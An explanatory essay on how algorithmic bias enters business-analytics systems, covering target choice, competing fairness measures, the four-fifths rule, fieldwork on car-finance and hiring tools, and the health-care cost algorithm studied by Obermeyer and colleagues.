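# Where Algorithmic Bias Enters Business-Analytics Systems

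## How a business-analytics system works and what bias in it means

Business analytics uses data and statistical models to predict outcomes and to recommend or make operating decisions. Banks use it to decide who gets a loan, retailers to set prices, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, police forces to place patrols, and employers to sort job applications. Over roughly the past decade, reporters and researchers have found many such systems whose decisions harm some groups more than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) describes several cases. The American retailer Staples adjusted its online prices according to how close a customer was to a competitor's store. Low-income customers paid more because they often lived farther from one. Amazon chose areas for free same-day delivery by their concentration of Prime subscribers.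 This excluded predominantly Black neighbourhoods, in some places even when every surrounding neighbourhood had the service.

An unequal result like this can come from what the company chose to predict, from its data, from the model, from the staff who act on the predictions, or from a test that missed the problem. Following one system from beginning to end makes these causes easier to tell apart.

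### A hiring system from aim to evaluation

A retail chain, for example, may want better sales staff and have more applicants than its recruiters can interview. To train a model to help, someone has to turn that aim into a number the company records, such as first-year sales or the grade in a manager's annual review. This step is problem formulation, the first stage of a pipeline that continues through data collection, model development, deployment and evaluation. The recorded quantity that the model will predict is the target. Here the target is also a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one the organisation cares about. Both possible targets are flawed, because sales depend on the branch and shifts a person gets, and reviews depend on the manager. Label bias is the error that results when a target departs from the real goal by different amounts for different groups.

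The chain takes its data from its personnel files. It needs features (what it knew about each person when they applied, such as schooling and past jobs) and labels (the value of the target for that person). The files are incomplete because the chain has sales figures only for people it hired. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. Next year's applicants may also differ from past ones. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, distinguish the development sample, on which analysts build the model, from the use population, on which the company later runs it, and note that the two are not guaranteed to match.

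Analysts then clean the records, fill in missing values and divide the file. In a worked example of a loan system, Suresh and Guttag split 1,000 records into 600 for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model and 300 for the final test. Training means searching for a function f that turns an applicant's features x into a prediction close to the recorded outcome y. The analyst minimises the average of ℓ(y, f(x)), where ℓ is a penalty for being wrong. The average is taken over all the training records, so a group that makes up 5% of them has 5% of the weight, and a model can do badly on that group and still have a low average penalty. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that this can happen even with a perfectly representative sample. Usually, many models are also about equally accurate but treat groups differently, which is called model multiplicity. Choosing one of these models therefore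 affects how groups are treated, even if the analyst doesn't check for differences.

The model's prediction for an applicant is that applicant's score. The work up to this point is predictive analytics, which estimates an outcome. To choose an action, which is prescriptive analytics, the chain also needs a decision rule: a threshold, ranking or optimisation that turns scores into decisions. The chain might interview everyone above a cutoff, interview the 200 highest scorers, or use optimisation to fill vacancies in every branch within a training budget. The right cutoff depends on factors outside the model, such as how many interviews the recruiters can hold and how much a bad hire costs.

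The distinction matters for bias because the same scores can produce quite different gaps between groups, depending on the cutoff. Suppose men and women have the same average score, but the women's scores bunch more tightly around it. A larger share of men will pass if the cutoff is well above the average, and a larger share of women if it is well below. Any cutoff also separates people whose scores barely differ. Fu, Huang and Singh (2020) observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias* that strictly treating similar applicants similarly would require some randomness in the decisions, so that a few people with high scores lose out to people with lower ones. Whether that would be fair is still debated.

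In most firms, a recruiter sees the score and makes the decision. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation is called an override. Recruiters may override more readily for some groups than for others, which can make the final decisions uneven across groups even if the scores were not. Evaluation comes last in the pipeline, although analysts also test a model before launch. An evaluator has to choose which errors matter. Applicants mind being rejected when they would have done well, while the employer may worry more about hires who disappoint. The people hired this year supply next year's training records, creating a feedback loop in which the system's decisions shape the data it later learns from.

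### Why a gap between groups does not prove bias

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in errors, decisions or outcomes, whatever its cause. If the chain interviews 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, counting is enough to establish a disparity. Algorithmic bias is a stronger claim, namely that a system's outputs or decisions depart systematically from a stated standard, to the disadvantage of a group. The claim has no definite meaning until someone names the standard, which De-Arteaga and colleagues allow to be statistical, moral or regulatory.

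The gap between 30 and 20 percent could have several causes. With few applicants, it could be chance. The men might have had more sales experience, or the managers whose reviews served as the target might have marked women down. The percentages would be the same in each case. Comparing similar applicants helps somewhat. Fu and colleagues describe a measure called conditional statistical parity, which requires a lender to approve equal shares of each group among applicants who match on a legitimate feature, such as the ratio of debt to income. But someone has to decide which features are legitimate. A lender that counts neighbourhood as one could refuse whole districts, roughly as redlining did, and still satisfy the measure.

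The opposite mistake is to assume that a system is unbiased because no gap appears between groups. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, hiring practices at General Motors were biased against Black women, but checking by sex alone or race alone did not reveal it. The company hired women, mostly white office clerks, and Black workers, mostly men for the factory floor. Equal error rates can also hide bias. If managers underrate women and the model reproduces their ratings faithfully, it will look equally accurate for both sexes because the evaluator checks it against those same ratings.

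Even without data on race or sex, a system can get much of the same information from other variables, such as zip code, which computer scientists call redundant encoding. A company may still propose leaving those attributes out as a simpler standard. Amazon, for example, said it had used no data on race in planning same-day delivery. Leaving an attribute out can even do harm. In an example from De-Arteaga and colleagues, graduates who were the first in their family to attend college finish with lower grades than equally promising classmates. A model needs to include this fact about them to interpret their grades correctly, though it could also use it to mark them down for their background alone.

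### Three measures of fairness, and why they conflict

Researchers have proposed many formal standards, and three come up often. Fu and colleagues set them out using the example of a lender. Let A be the applicant's group (0 or 1), L = 1 if the lender grants the loan, and Y = 1 if the applicant would repay it.

Statistical parity holds when the lender approves the same share of each group:

P(L = 1 | A = 0) = P(L = 1 | A = 1)

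Equalized odds takes repayment into account. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and so must people who would default:

P(L = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(L = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Predictive parity concerns only the loans that the lender grants. The same share of them must turn out well in each group:

P(Y = 1 | L = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | L = 1, A = 1)

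Imagine a lender with 100 applicants from each group.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 50 | 30 |
| … of whom the lender approves | 40 | 24 |
| Applicants who would default | 50 | 70 |
| … of whom the lender approves | 10 | 14 |
| Approval rate (statistical parity) | 50% | 38% |
| Approval rate among repayers (equalized odds) | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate among defaulters (equalized odds) | 20% | 20% |
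| Share of loans repaid (predictive parity) | 80% | 63% |

This lender satisfies equalized odds but fails the other two criteria because the groups have different base rates, the shares that would repay (50% and 30%). If p is the base rate, t the share of repayers whom the lender approves and f the share of defaulters it approves, then the approval rate is tp + f(1 − p), or f + (t − f)p. Equalized odds requires t and f to be the same for both groups, so the approval rates must differ whenever p does, unless t equals f and the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate. With t and f fixed, the share of loans repaid, which is tp divided by the approval rate, also rises with p as long as some defaulters are approved. A lender could match both the approval rates and the repayment rates, for example by making 30 loans in each group, of which 24 are repaid. But it would then approve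 24 of the 50 repayers in one group (48%) and 24 of the 30 in the other (80%), which violates equalized odds. Only equal base rates remove the conflict entirely. Perfect prediction reconciles equalized odds with predictive parity, but leaves the approval rates unequal.

The best-known dispute over these measures was about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Fu and colleagues cite figures published by the news organisation ProPublica in 2016, which show that 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had a higher-risk label, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. This difference violates equalized odds. The company behind the tool defended it on the basis of predictive parity, replying that a given score meant the same risk in both groups. Because the recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups,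 both sides could be right about their own measure.

Strictly speaking, the company was describing calibration, which means that at every score, the same share of each group goes on to have the outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat calibration and predictive parity as nearly the same thing, but Fu and colleagues distinguish them because predictive parity is measured only on people above the cutoff, who are pooled regardless of their scores.

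The measures also require different data, which in practice may matter as much as their theoretical differences. Statistical parity requires only the decisions. Predictive parity requires outcomes for the people approved, which a lender eventually has. Equalized odds requires knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which no lender has on file. The table could include this only because its applicants are imaginary. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest choosing a measure by starting from whether the decision imposes a burden or provides a benefit. If it imposes a burden, such as denying bail, the main worry is people wrongly flagged, while if it provides a benefit, such as notice of a suitable job, the worry is people wrongly passed over. Calibration matters more if a human expert will read the score as a probability.

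### The four-fifths rule

American employment practice has long used a rough version of statistical parity. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Under the four-fifths rule, this ratio should be at least 0.8. If the loan table described hires, the ratio would be 38% ÷ 50% = 0.76. The employer would fall below the threshold even though it treated qualified applicants the same across groups, and unqualified applicants the same across groups.

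The four-fifths rule has to use the ratio of selection rates because the same difference can matter much more when rates are low. Rates of 50% and 45% give a ratio of 0.9, while rates of 10% and 5% give 0.5, though both pairs differ by five percentage points. The formula in De-Arteaga and colleagues limits the difference between the rates to 0.8, which almost any employer would satisfy. This is evidently a slip, since the sentence introducing the formula states the ratio correctly. The rule is crude with small numbers. If an employer hires five of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is exactly 0.8, and hiring one fewer woman lowers it to 0.6.

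A low ratio does not settle a case by itself. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission applies under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. It belongs to the doctrine of disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for a practice with unequal effects even if it did not intend them. The employer can defend the procedure by proving that it is job-related and a business necessity. The guidelines' future is now in doubt. In an opinion of 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The commission plans to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines, and the National Law Review reported a projected date of November 2026 for the final action, with effect from January 2027. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes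 EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not amend Title VII or abolish private and state-law claims, and the law firm Reed Smith has warned employers that less federal scrutiny does not mean no legal risk. The ratio remains a convenient summary of a disparity, whatever its legal force.

### The same disparity with two causes

These measures don't identify the cause of a gap, and the right repair depends on the cause. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with a story about two colleagues. One is building a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds pictures of women until the sexes are equally represented, and the system gets better at detecting women's smiles. The other is building a model to predict which job candidates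 are suitable, using ratings that human assessors gave earlier candidates. His model rates few women as suitable. He also adds many more women to the data, but the results don't change.

The smile detector had too few examples to learn from, while the hiring model had the wrong labels. Suresh and Guttag's later version represents this difference with a sampling step, s, which determines who gets into the data, and a measurement step, t, which turns a quality such as real qualification into a recorded value such as an assessor's rating. More data improves s but does not change t. If the assessors mark down three in ten of the qualified women they see, a thousand more ratings will show the same rate, and the model will only estimate the assessors' habit more precisely.

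The smile-detector story is a teaching example with no data behind it, and the 2021 version uses a model for detecting heart attacks instead. It is still useful because it separates two situations that the phrase "biased data" covers, and the shared label suggests the same remedy for both. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) raises a related objection to blaming the annotators who label data, because bias can enter earlier, through instructions someone else wrote for them. In the hiring case, that would mean examining the rating form as well as the assessors.

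### How researchers divide up the pipeline

Several research groups have listed the places where bias gets in. Suresh and Guttag wrote their list for machine learning in general, and the 2021 version added learning bias, for a total of seven sources of harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues adapted the idea to business operations. *Fair CRISP-DM* (Singh, Singh and Joshi, 2022) attaches fairness concerns to CRISP-DM, a six-phase procedure that companies commonly use for data mining. The table fits all three lists to one set of stages and shortens the longer ones.

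| Stage | Suresh and Guttag | De-Arteaga and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | No separate category | No separate category; prejudiced task definitions appear under model estimation | Defining fairness for the context; regulation; the role of humans; costs and benefits; funding bias |
| Data collection | Historical, representation and measurement bias | Sampling bias; differential subgroup validity; biased observed outcomes | Historical, aggregation, population, representation, measurement, sampling and self-selection bias |
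| Model development | Aggregation and learning bias | Coarse optimisation objectives; bias in the assumptions of the objective | Algorithmic, omitted-variable, cause-effect and temporal bias |
| Deployment | Deployment bias | Bias in adoption | Popularity, user-interaction, social and emergent bias |
| Evaluation | Evaluation bias | Joined to optimisation objectives under model estimation | Evaluation bias |

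Historical bias is present even when sampling and measurement are perfect, because the data record an unequal world. Representation bias, which is close to sampling bias, means that the data contain too little about some of the people the company will use the model on. Measurement bias covers poor proxies and uneven recording. In Suresh and Guttag's example, a manufacturer counts workers' errors at several plants but monitors one plant more closely. That plant will show more errors, which may lead to even closer monitoring. Differential subgroup validity means that a feature predicts well for one group and poorly for another. For example, a questionnaire that asks patients to report a "red rash" works only for certain skin colours.

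Aggregation bias comes from fitting a single model to groups for which the same facts point to different outcomes. Learning bias comes from modelling choices that widen an existing gap in performance, as when engineers shrink a model to save computing power and it keeps common patterns but loses rare ones. Deployment bias occurs when people use a model for a problem it wasn't built to solve, as when a court uses a reoffending score to set the length of a sentence. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a narrower "bias in adoption", in which people follow recommendations more faithfully for some groups than for others. Emergent bias appears after launch, when what the model predicts changes but the model stays the same.

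The lists differ on where some biases belong. Suresh and Guttag place aggregation bias in model building, as a limitation of the fitted function, while Singh and colleagues place it in the phase where analysts explore the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes a similar split between Suresh and Guttag and another widely used survey. Both placements are reasonable, because using one model for everyone is a fault only when the groups in the data differ, so the harm depends on both the data and the model. Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that their categories overlap, and the stage names are best read as places to look for bias.

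The more serious gap is in the first row, problem formulation, which only Singh and colleagues treat as a separate phase. *Bias by Design?* (2025), which compares such lists for health care, finds general agreement on three stages (data, model development and implementation), but the place of problem formulation is less settled. It comes before all the other stages, and *Prejudiced Futures?* (2025), on forecasting, describes how a biased specification of the problem can lead to biased data collection, then biased modelling and finally biased decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They advise returning to the formulation of the problem when outcomes in the data are biased, and for a prejudiced task they include the option of not building the system.

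### Which kind of study can see which stage

Each stage leaves different evidence, so researchers need different methods to study it. Problem formulation happens largely in meetings and seldom shows up in a dataset, so researchers study it by observing projects and interviewing the people who run them. To discover that a system predicts the wrong quantity, a researcher needs the deployed system's scores and a better measure of the real goal, and the system's owner usually has to supply both. Company records can reveal missing and unreliable data if they include some information about the people the company turned away earlier.

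Computational experiments work well for studying model development, since a researcher can hold the data fixed and swap one model for another. Schedules, allocations and repeated decisions play out over many rounds, often more than anyone can observe, so much of the research on them relies on mathematical models and their simplifying assumptions. To study how people use predictions, experimenters give them predictions and record what they do. An audit tests a system for disparities, from inside or outside the organisation. It can measure the end result of the whole pipeline, but an outsider who finds a disparity often cannot tell which stage produced it, which is part of the argument for examining the system as a whole.

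## What fieldwork shows about choosing what to predict

Researchers who have worked inside analytics teams, or sat in on their meetings, find that teams keep deciding what their model should predict for much of the project, changing the target as they learn which data they can get and what their models can do. In principle, a company settles this before anyone works with the data. CRISP-DM, the data-mining procedure that Singh and colleagues adapted, places the decision in its first phase but gives little guidance on how to make it.

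The choice of what to predict can determine who benefits even if every prediction is accurate. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of American universities that predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. With $20,000 a year, a university could pay one poor student's full tuition. It could instead offer $5,000 each to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere, and collect the remaining $15,000 from each, for a total of $240,000 over four years. A better model of how applicants respond to price would only make this strategy more effective. A university that wanted the most diverse class that could reach a given graduation rate would have to predict something else.

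### A car-finance project that kept changing its target

The main case in Passi and Barocas comes from a large American e-commerce and media company that they call DataVector. One of the two worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017, in a core team of eight to eleven people, and collected more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. The project belonged to a subsidiary, "CarCorp", which collected the details of people who wanted to buy a car on credit but had low credit scores (between 300 and 600) or a short credit history. CarCorp sold these details, called leads, to car dealers, who contacted the people and tried to arrange loans.

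CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some staff thought quality depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Since each dealer had its own approval process, the same person could be a good lead for one dealer and worthless to another. The team therefore set out to predict which dealer was most likely to finance each person, with dealers' decisions as the target.

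This plan failed for lack of data. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but dealers had little incentive to tell it whom they had approved, and few did. The data scientists advised the company to invest in collecting dealers' decisions. In the meantime, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

Credit scores were the obvious candidate because dealers relied on them heavily. A business analyst explained that two people could have the same age, income and housing costs but very different credit scores, so a dealer could finance one and not the other. The Fair Credit Reporting Act barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, and people had no reason to give consent to a company that made no loans. But for about a tenth of its leads, CarCorp had a score range, such as 476–525, from business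 partners or lending agencies. These ranges improved its predictions of who could get finance, so the team decided to try to predict the range for the rest.

The partners had drawn their score ranges differently. One might use 476–525 where another used 451–500 and 501–550, and a model cannot learn from overlapping categories. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile the ranges, the business analysts proposed having the model predict only whether a person's score was above 500. Market research and word of mouth in the industry suggested that approval became much more likely above that score. If only that threshold mattered, most of the ranges could be sorted into two classes.

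That left the range from 476 to 525, which contained many people and straddled the line. The models could separate those above the line from those below it only slightly better than chance. Free tax data by zip code did not help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but the data scientist could not tell whether it would be useful without buying it first, and they decided against it. Two months later the company stopped the project.

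By then the team was using a chain of proxies. The score range stood for the dealer's decision, the dealer's decision stood for the person's chance of getting a loan, and that chance stood for the quality of the lead. The fallback had also changed how people understood the original problem. The business analyst explained the failure by talking about how hard it was to tell one low credit score from another. He said people have good credit for one reason and bad credit for a thousand. He did not mention the project's original difficulty, which was deciding what a good lead was.

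### Who each target would have served

Someone with a credit score of 480 might live in an area where one dealer has often financed people like her. A system trained on dealers' decisions would probably send her details to that dealer, whereas a system with the 500 threshold would discard them. If it kept discarding such applications, the dealer might eventually stop making those loans. Predicting dealers' decisions therefore seems better for applicants, although CarCorp might still have set a minimum probability that left some people without a dealer.

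But a model that learns from dealers' decisions also learns their prejudices. If a dealer had been turning away creditworthy people from one group, the system would stop sending it people from that group. A system using the threshold would send dealers everyone with a credit score above 500, and might lead them to consider people they had previously ignored. Passi and Barocas do not say which target is fairer, because the answer depends on whether one cares more about widening access to loans or about correcting dealers' bias. The argument for the threshold also depends on credit scores being less biased than dealers, which their fieldwork could not test. Because CarCorp never used either system, these arguments are about likely effects rather than measured disparities.

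The fieldwork does establish how CarCorp arrived at its target. The staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of the choice, and missing data, a privacy law, the price of a dataset and a convenient threshold mattered more than anyone's views on fairness. The threshold of 500 appealed to the team partly because it saved a data scientist the work of reconciling the ranges, but someone who saw only the last version of the model might conclude that the company had set out to exclude people with scores below it. The notes also show that the company could have collected dealers' decisions but didn't, and no amount of work on the model could have made up for that.

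### Hiring tools that learn from earlier judgements

CarCorp couldn't get the dealers' judgements, but employers have plenty of judgements by their own managers and recruiters, which are tempting to predict. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019), in *Hiring Algorithms*, studied a multinational consumer-goods company, "MultiCo", which had bought a tool for selecting graduate trainees in Europe. More than 10,000 people applied each year for 100 places. Between October 2018 and April 2019, the researchers spent 726 hours observing the work around the tool, including 110 meetings and 27 selection events, and held 32 formal and 18 informal interviews.

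The vendor promised to remove bias from hiring. To build the model, MultiCo used performance appraisals to choose 40 top-performing employees, who played computer games meant to measure cognitive, social and emotional traits and recorded answers to interview questions. The algorithm then gave each applicant a percentage for how closely their traits matched those of the top performers. In effect, MultiCo had defined a promising applicant as someone who resembled 40 people with high appraisal scores. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) quotes another vendor that offers to "replicate your top performers", and warns that bias can be hard to define in a model tailored to a single team or role. A sample of 40 may include very few people from any one group to compare.

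A pilot seemed to support the tool. Assessors at MultiCo had tended to choose extroverted candidates, whereas the employees rated as top performers were less extroverted than the average employee. The HR managers concluded that the assessors were biased. They may have been right, but they assumed that the appraisals had identified the best employees.

The disagreement became open once staff were using the tool. A sales manager wanted to hire his intern, who had done well in the job but scored 30%. Other managers worried that they would be "cloning people", and several began assessing candidates on qualities the tool did not measure. In spring 2019 an analysis showed that human assessors had rejected applicants with match scores of 92%. The HR manager asked whether the tool worked, and the analytics manager asked whether the human assessment did. The comparison could not settle either question,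 because both the match score and the assessors' verdict were proxies for job performance, which MultiCo would never observe for the people it rejected. Van den Broek and colleagues studied how people argued about fairness and give no selection rates by sex or ethnicity, so their account cannot show whether the tool helped or hurt any group.

Developers sometimes hope to avoid such arguments by leaving the experts out. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) follows developers who began a hiring system with that aim. Over two years, the developers alternated between excluding and including the experts' knowledge, and ended up combining the two. Getting experts to help can also be difficult, because developers often have no authority over them. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (2024) reports a four-year study of this problem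 at a fashion company.

*Ethical Considerations in Algorithm Construction* (Coron and Porcher, 2026) describes a CV-screening tool at a French telecommunications company with about 90,000 employees, which received more than 100,000 CVs a year. The tool compared the words in each CV with those in the job advertisement. Data scientists tested it by comparing its top 20 candidates for a job with the recruiters' top 20, and found 84% agreement. They also discussed CVs with recruiters and adjusted the tool to bring its results closer to theirs. The 84% figure measures only how closely the tool matched the recruiters, whose choices may themselves have been prejudiced.

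The company was also building a system to recommend training courses, but it had no record of whether employees liked the courses they took. The data scientists therefore assumed that someone who spent less than five minutes on an online course disliked it, and that someone who logged on several times liked it. Under this rule, an employee whom customers kept interrupting could be counted as disliking a course or liking it, depending on whether the employee logged back on.

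Gender data caused an open dispute. The lawyers wanted to leave it out to prevent discrimination, while the data scientists wanted to use it to detect and correct bias in the records. HR managers feared lawsuits and sided with the lawyers, and the company excluded the data. Without such data, a team will find it harder to check whether its results differ between men and women. Coron and Porcher could follow this dispute because one of them managed the training project in 2016 and 2017 and did covert research alongside her job. She had more than 230 internal documents, but both formal interviews were with data scientists, so the evidence about the lawyers and recruiters comes mostly from notes and paperwork.

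This fieldwork cannot show how often companies choose their targets in these ways. Each account covers one organisation, and Passi and Barocas picked the CarCorp project because problem formulation was especially visible in it, though they saw similar things in other projects at the same company. Researchers would need a sample of companies to estimate how common the practice is, and data on the people affected to estimate how much harm it does.

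### What practitioners say about fairness

Interviews reach more organisations, but they rely on what people remember and are willing to say. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. They recruited most participants through an open call on LinkedIn, and did not mention fairness when recruiting, so as not to attract only people who already cared about it. Participants included engineers, data scientists, researchers and managers, with an average of about four and a half years of experience. The interviews averaged 45 minutes.

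Many of the 26 participants initially confused fairness with accuracy, though a model can be accurate overall and still fail a small group. One said of a Covid-19 dataset that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair." Another had never heard of fairness in this sense. When asked to define fairness, 12 talked about the quality of the data and the results, 10 about the model's behaviour, such as its sensitivity to protected attributes, and 4 about ethical conduct more broadly. Their examples of fairness problems were mostly about unbalanced or unrepresentative data. None of the themes Boufaied and colleagues drew from these answers was about whether the team had chosen the right thing to predict.

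Teams often put model performance, deadlines and missing features ahead of fairness. They balanced and cleaned their data inconsistently, and documentation of what fairness required was patchy. The researchers asked the last 14 interviewees how they promoted fairness and classed every answer as describing no formal technique. Similarly, at CarCorp, other concerns decided the outcome without anyone having to argue against fairness.

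The study's method limits these findings. When participants did not know the term, the interviewers explained it and gave an example, so the more thoughtful answers later in those interviews partly reflect the explanation. Several participants worked on projects such as remote sensing or optical detection, where unequal treatment of people may rarely come up. Percentages from 26 volunteers are also not reliable estimates for the profession. The earlier interview studies that Boufaied and colleagues list are similar in size, with 16 to 35 participants.

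### A classroom test of diagnosis

Lack of time and other priorities might explain why practitioners neglect fairness. A classroom exercise described in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) removed most of those pressures by asking students only to look for the causes of a harm. The 37 participants were graduate students in a course on the ethics of machine learning, and all had taken at least one earlier machine-learning class. After a lecture of about 45 minutes on how choices at each stage of the pipeline can cause harm, they formed small teams and picked a field such as finance or child welfare. The teams had 30 minutes to discuss what a system in that field predicts, what harm it does, where in the pipeline the harm might come from, and what could remedy it. Each student handed in written answers.

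Teams had trouble even with the first question. The finance team said its system assessed creditworthiness, and the social-media team said its system predicted whether an article was fake, but neither said which recorded quantity would represent it. In the organ-transplant team, some students wrote that the model would decide who should receive a transplant, and others that it would predict who would receive one at a given hospital. A model that predicts who would receive one learns to reproduce the hospital's past decisions, including any unfair ones. The professionals at MultiCo faced much the same ambiguity when they used appraisals to identify whom they should hire.

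Students also struggled to connect harms to causes. The child-welfare team was concerned about harm to Black communities and suggested that the tool's racial categories (White, Black and Other) were too coarse. Black and colleagues saw no plausible way for the coarse categories to produce that harm, because Black families had their own category. The finance team blamed developers' biases without explaining how these would affect a lending decision.

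The remedies had similar problems. The child-welfare team proposed choosing the training cases at random, which would not correct records that were already skewed. A team working on software that monitors online exams for cheating wanted to reduce errors by telling students which behaviour would trigger a warning. Several teams either blamed "biased data" and recommended collecting more data, or asked for human oversight without considering how the humans would decide. Black and colleagues accept that such answers can be correct but consider them too vague to act on, and use the exercise to argue for more practical tools.

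The exercise was small and had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether a longer lecture, more time or practical experience would have helped. The published account describes the types of mistake but not how many students made each one. The students also had no working system on which to test their guesses. Researchers with access to an algorithm for allocating extra health care were able to trace a racial disparity to its use of cost as the target.

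## What deployed systems show about predicting the wrong quantity

If a hospital uses predicted cost to choose its sickest patients for extra care, even a perfect prediction will make a group look healthier than it is when less is spent on that group than on another at the same level of illness. Cost is a tempting target because sicker people cost more on average and hospitals usually have detailed spending records from insurance claims, but no single record of how ill each patient is.

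### How an accurate score can be biased

Suppose two groups of patients have equal medical need, measured by their number of chronic conditions. Insurers spend $1,000 a year per condition on patients in group A but only $800 on patients in group B, perhaps because people in group B live farther from a clinic. A model predicts every patient's cost exactly, and the hospital offers extra care to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $4,000. A patient in group A qualifies with four conditions, but a patient in group B with four conditions has a predicted cost of only $3,200 and needs a fifth to qualify.

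The difference in admissions can be much larger than the 20% difference in spending. If each group has ten patients with exactly four conditions and five with more than four, the hospital admits 15 patients from group A and 5 from group B.

More generally, let H be a patient's number of conditions, k the spending per condition in that patient's group, and c the cutoff. The hospital admits the patient when kH ≥ c, or H ≥ c/k, so patients in a group with lower spending per condition have to be sicker to be admitted. The label bias comes from this difference in k between groups. If k were $800 for everyone, the hospital could lower the cutoff to $3,200 and admit the right people.

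The score in this example is calibrated for cost, because patients with a score of $4,000 go on to cost $4,000 in either group. It is miscalibrated for need, because patients with that score have four conditions if they are from group A and five if they are from group B. As with the hiring model that learned from assessors' ratings, more data would not fix the problem, and an evaluator who checked the predictions only against the recorded target would miss it.

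### The health-care algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in a commercial product that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

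The researchers studied primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but did not use race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

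At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that, among patients with the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The score was nevertheless roughly calibrated for cost. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

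In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, on average, than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Differences in the patients' specific illnesses explained some of this gap, but $1,144 remained after the researchers controlled for them. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. The researchers suggest that problems with transport, work or child care keep some poorer patients from getting treatment, and that patients' distrust of doctors and doctors' prejudice may also contribute. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one might expect if they were getting care later.

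To estimate how many people the bias affected, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They replaced healthier white patients just above a cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation is a better measure of the problem's size than of what a repaired model would achieve, because it used patients' actual conditions, which a model would have to predict. The count of conditions also depends on diagnosis, so it can miss illnesses in people who seldom see a doctor. If that happens more often to Black patients, the study understates the difference in need.

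### Training on a different target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and leaving out race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

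| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of these patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but all three did reasonably well on the other outcomes. The racial make-up of the group varied far more, with the Black share nearly doubling between the first model and the last. A developer who compared the models only on accuracy might miss this difference and treat the choice between them as a minor technical matter.

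The doctors who made most of the enrolment decisions corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%.

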